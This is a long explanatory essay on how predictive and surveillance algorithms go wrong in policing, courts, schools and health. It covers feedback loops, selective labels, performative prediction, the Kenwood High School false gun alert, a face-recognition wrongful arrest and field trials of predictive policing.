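The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide a check on police data. She added that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. That makes the comparison more plausible but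 does not settle it, because people also use drugs indoors away from home, such as in nightclubs. The feedback result does not depend on where drug users live, but it does depend on the 20% figure, which nobody measured.

A simulation of Baltimore produced less uniform results. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps. Using the city's real crime records, they distributed 40 or 400 simulated officers among its neighbourhoods each day for 300 days. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance. The simulation used detected crimes in the next day's forecast. In four of the eight settings, it also used a random 40% of all crimes, to represent residents' reports.

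PredPol's algorithm led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and it was usually the fairest on average. But its patrols became less evenly distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six settings for maps based on a month of data and three for maps based on a year. Semsar and colleagues think it could become the less fair system over a longer period.

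The direction of the drift depended on which crime records the algorithm used. With all crime records, PredPol's algorithm mostly over-policed White neighbourhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton, giving them a larger share of the police than their share of crime. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods. White neighbourhoods had a larger share of all crime than of aggravated assaults, which probably explains some of the difference. Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most simulations.

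The two studies measured over-policing against different standards, so their results do not contradict each other. Lum and Isaac compared forecasts with an outside estimate of drug use, whereas the Baltimore simulation treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If Baltimore's police had recorded a larger share of the crimes in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, the extra patrols there would look justified in the simulation.

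The Baltimore researchers also assumed that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. They describe an earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that used different reporting rates for the districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Its forecasts relied only on victims' reports, so patrols could not bias the data, but the forecasts still showed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

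Simulations like these can show that a feedback loop follows from certain assumptions, and which assumptions matter most. The urn model shows that the loop does not require prejudiced officers, and the Baltimore study gives a reason not to assume that every city will repeat the Oakland pattern. But simulations cannot show how strong the loop is in a real city, which depends on how much extra crime patrols find, whether they deter crime, and whether officers follow the forecasts. Deterrence would weaken the loop by reducing the crimes recorded where police go. Officials in Plainfield said they had never used the software to direct patrols. If so, its forecasts could not have created a loop there.

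*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, covers feedback loops in predictive policing. The agency cautioned that a simple simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities" (quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin), but still considered the risk serious enough to require safeguards. There is little field evidence. Semsar and colleagues mention a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did, but the trial did not examine the effects of long-term use.

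### Outcomes that nobody observes

Court records do not show what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which cases get a label.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released are arrested for a new offence before trial. The other 300 stay in jail. If the court had released everyone, between 70 and 370 would have been arrested, and the court cannot narrow that range from its records alone.

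Mistaken decisions to detain people therefore stay hidden. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, the mistake appears in the data and perhaps in the newspapers, but a needless detention looks the same as a necessary one. If officials adjust a risk tool whenever they see it fail, they will keep lowering the threshold for detention, because they never see a failure that would justify raising it.

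When a school's weapon scanner raises an alarm, staff search the bag, so they discover the false alarms. But if the scanner misses a gun, the gun may leave the school at the end of the day without staff finding out.

Selective labels can also bias a model that developers train on the cases with known outcomes. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants whose files look identical and release only the 50 whose relatives have come to court to support them. Suppose 10% of those released reoffend, and 40% of those jailed would have reoffended if released. A model trained on the released defendants would give everyone with this file a 10% risk. If a court then used that score to release all 100, 25 would reoffend instead of the predicted 10.

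A researcher can recover some of the missing outcomes if the court assigns cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the extra people whom lenient judges release show how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. Outcomes are still missing for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

### When retraining settles on a bad model

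Predictions can also change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the data that result when people use model θ. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

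PR(θ) = E[error of θ on Z], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model better fits D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. Retraining a stable model on this data returns the same model, which a developer could easily take as evidence that the model is right.

An invented court shows why it might not be. The court cannot tell its defendants apart, so the model gives them all the same risk of missing a hearing. Without a model, 20% would miss one. A higher score leads to stricter conditions, with more appointments to keep and more chances to miss one:

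true risk = 20% + 0.6 × predicted risk

The first model, trained on old records, predicts that 20% of defendants will miss a hearing. Once the court acts on that prediction, 32% do, so the developers retrain the model to predict 32%. The true figure then rises to 39%, and to 44% after another round of retraining. The process settles at 50%, where the prediction matches the outcome. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but two and a half times as many defendants miss hearings as before the court had a model.

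| Predicted risk | Defendants who miss a hearing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.23 |
| 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The stable model has the largest error of any prediction the court could use. Choosing the model with the smallest error, or performative risk, would not solve the problem either, because a model can predict well by making a bad outcome almost certain. Predictions of 0% and 100% tie for the lowest error, but four times as many people miss hearings when the prediction is 100%.

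This example deliberately gives the score a strong effect on behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model, and the error measure is mathematically well behaved, retraining converges on a stable model that is close to the one with the lowest performative risk. With stronger responses, these two models can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable model has the highest performative risk, and that standard retraining can lead to it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, stability does not imply the lowest performative risk, or vice versa.

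### Accurate because it did harm

The same method applies to the hypothetical radiotherapy policy described earlier. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if, after the model's release, some group fares worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC then stays the same or rises. If the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, the earlier survival rates give the following results for 100 patients in each group.

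| | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After release | 20 | 60 | 120 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were predicted to survive and the share of deaths that were predicted. Before release, the model correctly predicted 60 of the 100 survivors and 60 of the 100 deaths, which gives an AUC of 0.60. After release, it correctly predicted 60 of the 80 survivors and 80 of the 120 deaths, which gives 0.71. The AUC rose because all 20 extra deaths were in the group predicted to die. A youth service that offered mentoring only to the teenagers with the best predicted prospects could produce the same pattern.

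In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such cases can occur without extreme treatment effects, and with treatments that help patients on average. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

A calibration check would detect a change here, because the model predicted 40% survival for the first group and only 20% survived. But good calibration after release is not evidence of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved, for a simple setting, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after release only if its release changed nobody's treatment or the change in treatment had no effect on outcomes.

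Retraining could remove even this sign of trouble. A new model trained on the latest records would correctly predict 20% survival for untreated patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital would keep withholding treatment, and survival in the next records would match the prediction, which makes the model stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

### When prevention looks like error

Conversely, a warning that leads to effective help can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a city's model identifies 100 people at high risk of violence and 100 at low risk. Without help, 40 of the first group and ten of the second would be attacked within a year. The city offers protection to the high-risk group, and only 15 of them are attacked. The share of warnings that appear correct falls from 40% to 15%, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Protection spared 25 people, but an official who looked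 only at accuracy might cancel the programme.

A retrained model would estimate the first group's risk at 15%, not much above the other group's 10%. If the city then stopped protecting the first group, the number attacked would return to 40. To avoid this, developers need to record who received help and predict what would happen without it.

Whether a change in AUC is a good or bad sign depends on who gets help under the new policy and who got it before. The table summarises van Amsterdam and colleagues' results.

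| Who gets help under the model | Who got help before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| People at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| People at low risk | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| People at low risk | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

These rules hold only when there are two groups, the earlier policy treated everyone alike, and the population otherwise stays the same. In practice, accuracy can also fall because the model never suited the place where it is used or because conditions changed.

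If police visit someone after a warning of an attack and no attack follows, the records may not show whether they prevented one or bothered someone harmless. A company with a useless product can therefore claim that its warnings prevented the attacks they predicted. Testing that claim requires a record of which warnings people acted on, and some similar warnings that nobody acted on. Comparing the two groups could still mislead, because officers probably respond first to the warnings that seem most serious. The comparison is fairest when the warnings to act on are chosen at random.

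## What happens to people after a wrong output

A wrong output usually harms people through how others act on it. A reviewer may dismiss a false weapon alert, or police may handcuff a teenager because of it. A risk score that is too low does harm if it leads someone to withhold protection they would otherwise have given.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert software, which checks the school's camera images for guns, flagged him, and police arrived 19 minutes after the alert. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, but the dispatch time is from the students' later legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

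| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

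Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the teenagers to their knees. According to the complaint, the officers handcuffed and searched all four, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they detained four and searched one. None of the teenagers had a gun. Footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows that when the officers looked at the image afterwards, several thought it showed a bag. The students allege that the officers had the image before they drew their weapons but did not examine it.

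People checked the alert twice before the principal saw it. The software had estimated a 90% probability of a gun, according to the complaint, and Omnilert's monitoring staff approved the alert and passed it on. The three officials then corrected the error within two minutes. The first officer arrived 17 minutes after their correction.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why cancelling the alert had not stopped the response. The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which someone looking closely at an image on a phone could easily miss. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. Principals receive these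 alerts for information only, and the district expects them to contact its central security staff if they are worried.

The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district produced no attendance logs. The investigators also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

An invented example shows how much a weakness like this can matter. Suppose software sends 1,000 false alerts to a district's reviewers, who cancel 990 of them, and armed police respond to the other ten. If one in 200 cancellations doesn't reach someone, and that person calls the police, there will be about five more armed responses, a third of the total. The reviewers had already cancelled those five alerts, so more careful review would not prevent the responses, but a dispatcher could prevent them by checking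 whether each alert was still active.

### Who was at fault

The school system, the police and the vendor all defended their part in the response. The superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to check. Police said officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed".

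The company later apologised to the students. In a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, it said that it sends anything that might be a gun for human review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The risk of missing a gun supports a low threshold only if false alerts rarely bring armed officers, and the company cannot work out how often they do from the detector's accuracy alone.

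The number of false alerts is also disputed. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 alerts would therefore have reached the district, and fewer than four would have required the police. The students' lawyers describe more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, which may be too high because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But if scores near 90% were common among the forwarded alerts, nobody should have read them as the probability that police were needed.

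Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects, not a person's race or gender. That reasoning rebuts the claim that the software deliberately singles out Black pupils, but it does not show that false alerts are equally common for everyone, since a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes with some skin tones, clothes or lighting. Finding out would require comparing false-alert rates between groups of pupils. Examining the software also could not show whether the principal or the officers would have treated white teenagers differently.

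The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The students' lawyers want changes that depend less on people's memory. In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they propose that cancellations enter the dispatch system automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. Either of the first two measures could have stopped the response at 7:21.

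The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. The students allege negligence and unlawful searches, and they want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training. No court has ruled on the allegations. Allen started therapy, according to The Baltimore Banner, and avoids the benches where police detained him. He told WMAR-2 News that he sometimes waits indoors after practice because he no longer feels safe eating or drinking outside.

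### A face on a forged card

In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the forged cards through Clearview AI, a face-recognition service that compares a photograph with a large collection and returns the most similar faces. It returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

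Officers arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. By her account, she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on 24 December, a little over five months after her arrest. Several outlets round this up to six months. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct, so the facial-recognition match may not account for all of her time in jail. She says she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail.

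Beyond the false match, the police investigation failed in ways that better software would not have fixed. The photograph came from a forged card, so even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card, not who had carried it into the bank. In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, acknowledged that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the bank's surveillance photographs, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

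Lipps also alleges that Fargo's detective never corroborated the match. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, no bank witness had identified her, and both West Fargo and state policies forbid officers to rely on a face match alone. She alleges that she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that her financial records would have cleared her if anyone had checked them. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo's police had the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing supported it, while Fargo's police had her arrested.

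Lipps is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million, and the city has declined to comment. Before she sued, the police department stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of face-recognition leads.

A face match needs independent support because the software selects people who look like the suspect, including innocent people. If it compares a suspect's photograph with 100 million faces and wrongly matches only one in a million, it will return about 100 innocent people. An officer who compares one of their pictures with the suspect's and sees a resemblance has learned almost nothing new. A witness who picks that person out of a line-up may be misled by the same resemblance. Travel records, phone data or a stolen item would be better evidence because they do not depend on the face.

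Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre that works on police accountability, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests that followed a face-recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. She attributes many of them to officers who did not verify the result. The count is a minimum because police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes, according to Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, so a defendant may never learn that software was involved. The count also cannot give an error rate, because no one knows how many searches led police to the right person.

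### Monitoring what pupils write

Some schools use software to read what pupils type on school accounts. One product, Gaggle, looks for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and drug use, and alerts school staff. Lurye (2025) analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in the Associated Press report *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms*. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

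Most of those errors probably led to nothing worse than an awkward conversation for the pupil, but some had more serious effects. The software flagged photography students' work as nudity and removed the pictures from their accounts. The students had to show their own copies to prove the software wrong.

In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan wrote an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in an online chat. Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, detected it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers questioned and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school. The software had found a real message containing violent words, but treating it as a threat was a mistake, and adults had the chance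 to read it in context before anyone called the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a teachable moment.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases, about one alert in seven, in which authorities used a state law to have a pupil examined for mental illness without consent. Some of those examinations may have prevented a suicide and others may have frightened a child who was in no danger, but the total doesn't show how many did either.

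School officials who defend the monitoring say it has saved lives by alerting them to pupils in crisis, and some think this justifies the intrusion. The argument has merit, since a suicidal pupil may write what they will not say aloud, and a counsellor who follows up on three alerts to find one pupil in trouble is using the time well. But it justifies only helping the pupil, not arresting them.

### Misses that reassure

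A system that underestimates a danger can do more harm than having no system if people take fewer precautions because of it. Spain's police use VioGén, a risk-assessment system for women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of yes-or-no questions, the software calculates a risk level from negligible to extreme, and that level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the rating, but the New York Times investigation *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024) reported that officers accept the software's rating about 95% of the time.

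Lobna Hemid went to the police after her husband beat her. The VioGén system rated her as low risk, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her about seven weeks later. Satariano and Toll Pifarré found that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In 55 of the 98 such killings examined in a judicial review, the system had rated the woman as being at negligible or low risk.

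These figures are horrifying, but they do not by themselves show that the ratings are worthless. Suppose the system rates 85,000 women as low risk and 15,000 as higher risk, and that one in 10,000 of the first group and four in 10,000 of the second are killed in a year. About 8.5 women die in the low-risk group and six in the higher-risk group. Nearly 60% of the deaths follow a low rating, even though the system correctly identified a group at four times the risk. If protection prevents some deaths in the higher-risk group, that share rises further.

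Juan José López-Ossorio, an Interior Ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, argued that there would be more killings without it. That is plausible, because before 2007 Spain had no common method for deciding which women to protect. To test the claim, the ministry would need to compare outcomes under VioGén with outcomes under another way of allocating the same officers. These figures come from the version that the ministry replaced with VioGén 2 in 2025, so they don't measure how well the present system works.

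The 95% figure is just as hard to interpret. Officers might agree with the software because it is usually right, because they have no time to look further, or because they have to justify overriding its rating. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone would have to check whether officers overrode the rating more often when it was wrong.

Omnilert faces a similar complaint over an alleged missed detection. In January 2025, a pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that the company's software was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting. The lawsuit also alleges that the company had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on lighting, distance, camera placement and the gun's visibility. The court has not ruled on these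 claims. A school that knew about those limits could have kept other precautions in places its cameras covered poorly.

### Accepting too much and ignoring too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect, and some without. People with the aid missed events that it did not flag, while people without it caught more of those events by watching the instruments. People with the aid also followed its wrong advice, even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

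Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
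| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A police reviewer who sees "90%" beside a blurred image is in a similar position to these radiologists, but usually has less training and less time.

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Hospitals have the longest record of it. In a 2013 alert on medical device alarms, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Some staff had turned alarms down or off. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

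Even a reviewer who isn't tired can miss things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) showed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that much of this increase came from answering too quickly, since most of it disappeared when volunteers could take back an answer. Their task was simple, so the result may not carry over to a tired reviewer watching thousands of cameras, but a button that lets the reviewer reverse a hasty cancellation takes little effort to add.

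The same system can make some people too dismissive of alerts and others too trusting. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alerts may dismiss a real gun, while an officer who sees only the one alert that got through may assume that someone has already checked it. Lowering the alert threshold to miss fewer guns also produces more false alerts, which makes reviewers more likely to dismiss a real gun.

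### Can human review catch the mistakes?

Governments often respond to concerns about wrong outputs by requiring a person to make the final decision. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and seldom know which is which. Second, the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject, the vendor can say that its product only advises, and the employee who failed to catch a mistake gets the blame for it.

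One of Green's own experiments supports the first part of the argument. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to use a risk score to help predict how defendants would behave before trial. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. In response to the score, they also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. The participants were not judges and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so evidence from real courts is a better guide to what judges do.

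The best evidence that staff do not simply follow wrong scores comes from a software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For a time, the tool showed the staff who answer child-welfare calls some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared these scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it does not show that the decisions were good overall. But it observed trained staff handling real cases, and nobody had warned them about the fault.

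The two findings are compatible because the Allegheny staff had information that the score did not include. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. Green and Chen's volunteers had only a short description of each defendant, most of which the score already reflected. A reviewer who has no information beyond the score can only agree with it or guess. A reviewer who checks the wrong thing is in the same position. In Los Angeles, officers confirmed that plates matched a hot list, but the list was wrong.

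Reviewers also need time and authority to reject a wrong output. Omnilert told CBS News that its monitors approved the Kenwood alert within seconds. Officials who took up to two minutes over the same event saw that there was no gun. West Fargo's investigators were free to drop a lead they could not support. A reviewer who has to clear hundreds of alerts in a shift, or who expects blame for a missed gun but none for a needless police visit, will find it much harder to reject an alert.

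Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and reject the plan. The reviewers at Kenwood were right, so evidence about reviewers would not be enough for a weapon detector. The district would also have to show that a cancellation reaches everyone who can summon the police. It could test this in an afternoon by sending a test alert, cancelling it two minutes later and asking all 15 recipients what they believed was happening.

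## What field trials show about benefit and harm

A forecast makes people safer only if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, and that action works. Testing this requires comparing places or cases where staff had the predictions with similar ones where they did not. Such comparisons are rare. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had reviewed 161 studies of forecasts of where crime will happen. Of these, 155 mainly tested accuracy on past data, and only six gave strong evidence about effects in the field.

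### Twice the accuracy in Los Angeles

The best-known trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, covering 510 days. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the earthquake-inspired algorithm behind PredPol against the department's own crime analysts. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately marked 150-metre squares, usually 20 per shift, and a random draw decided whose map officers received. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers visited the squares when they had time.

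The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. The researchers checked each method in one division, Southwest, on days when officers were using the other method's map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's.

The headline result was that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4% does not come from comparing the two kinds of day. It comes from fitting a line to the daily figures:

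crimes that day = division's average without patrols + β × minutes spent in the squares

On algorithm days, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (β = −0.00098). At the average level of patrolling, this is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58, a reduction of about 7%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14% for this reduction. On analyst days, there was about half a crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes (β = −0.00047). The difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

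The slope could also have another explanation. The draw determined which map officers used, but their time in the squares depended on how many calls they had to answer. A quiet day could bring both fewer crimes and more patrol time, even if the patrols prevented nothing. The size of the effect also raises doubt. If the squares contained only 4.7% of crime, preventing all of it would not produce a 7.4% fall in the total, so patrols would have to prevent crime elsewhere too. Mohler and colleagues suggest that offenders who see an officer may lie low for hours, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

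The crime counts in the paper allow a simpler comparison, which keeps the protection of the random draw.

| Division | Crimes per day with the algorithm's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way. Doubling the accuracy of the forecasts therefore made no detectable difference to crime. Officers patrolled under both conditions, so this result does not show that the patrols were useless.

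Two of the original researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, later accepted part of this. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) wrote that the estimates were not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had. But CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evidence on crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement over the analysts' maps. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and three of the other researchers in the trial sat on its advisory board.

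### Patrolling blocks where little happens

*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) tested three responses to a forecast by randomly dividing 20 police districts into four groups of five. Every day the software chose three squares in each district, each about the size of a city block, for one eight-hour shift. In the first group, officers heard at roll call which squares the software had chosen. In the second, a marked car patrolled only those squares, and in the third an unmarked car did so. The fourth group policed as usual, without the software.

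The districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the chosen squares than the control districts, an estimated reduction of about three crimes per district over three months. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 73% to a rise of 78%. Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars brought no apparent benefit. In a separate three-month phase aimed at violent crime, none of the responses clearly helped.

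Crime on a single block during a single shift is so rare that even a large percentage change is hard to detect. In the control districts, about 40% of daytime shifts passed without a property crime anywhere in the district. Even if the benefit was real, it took a lot of patrol time. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimate that one marked car in each of the city's 21 districts, for one shift a day, would prevent 256 serious property crimes a year. That is about 240 hours of patrol for each crime prevented. They noted that taking cars off general duties might have slowed responses to other calls, but did not measure this.

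No group in Philadelphia patrolled blocks chosen by another method, so the trial could not show whether the software chose them well. An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, made that comparison. According to RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), three districts sent officers on overtime to blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime in the coming month. Three similar districts sent officers on overtime to blocks where crimes had recently clustered. The evaluators found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime more, but with only six districts they could have missed a moderate benefit.

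Shreveport's police also did not carry out the plan. The monthly meetings for commanders to agree on tactics never took place, and the hours spent on the operation fell by more than 60% from start to end. The model may have added little, since the blocks it highlighted hardly changed from month to month.

In one Shreveport command, which covered two of the three districts, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. This figure probably overstates the effect, because it comes from the best-performing command in its best months. Officers there stopped people for minor violations in the highlighted blocks, checked them for warrants and asked those without warrants for information about burglaries. RAND's evaluators thought this approach deserved another test. They tested for effects on crime and cost, but not on the residents whom officers stopped.

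### A list without a plan

Chicago police had a forecast but no settled response to it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people, by comparing them with people who had similar records but were not on the list. This is weaker than random assignment because the two groups might have differed in ways the records did not capture.

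People on the list were more likely than the others to be arrested for a shooting, but no more or less likely to be shot or killed. The programme had no detectable effect on the city's homicides. According to Fortune (2016), the list was originally meant to help social workers reach people before any violence occurred. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers instead used it to find suspects in unsolved shootings. Some of those arrests may have been correct, and others may have happened only because the person was on the list, but the evaluation cannot distinguish between them.

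Supporters of such forecasts can reply that the Chicago programme used a poor list and did hardly any prevention work. Hollywood himself blamed the way the police carried out the programme more than the idea behind it. Forecasts have also improved. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough To Help Prevent It*, Kapustin, Heller and Jelveh (2023) trained a model on the arrest and victimisation records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 13% were shot within the next 18 months, a rate that Kapustin and colleagues put at 128 times that of the average Chicagoan. Because the model predicted who would be shot, an arrest could not make its forecast look correct, as it can when a model predicts arrests.

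A programme that halved that risk would save about 32 of every 500 people it served from being shot. No patrol scheme described above has an effect close to that size. About 87% of the people selected would not have been shot in that period, so the response needs to do them little harm.

Another Chicago trial tested a response of that kind. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) studied 2,456 men referred by an algorithm, outreach workers or the prison and parole system, and randomly chose which of them to offer 18 months of paid work with cognitive behavioural therapy. The main measure, an index of involvement in serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes they had tested.

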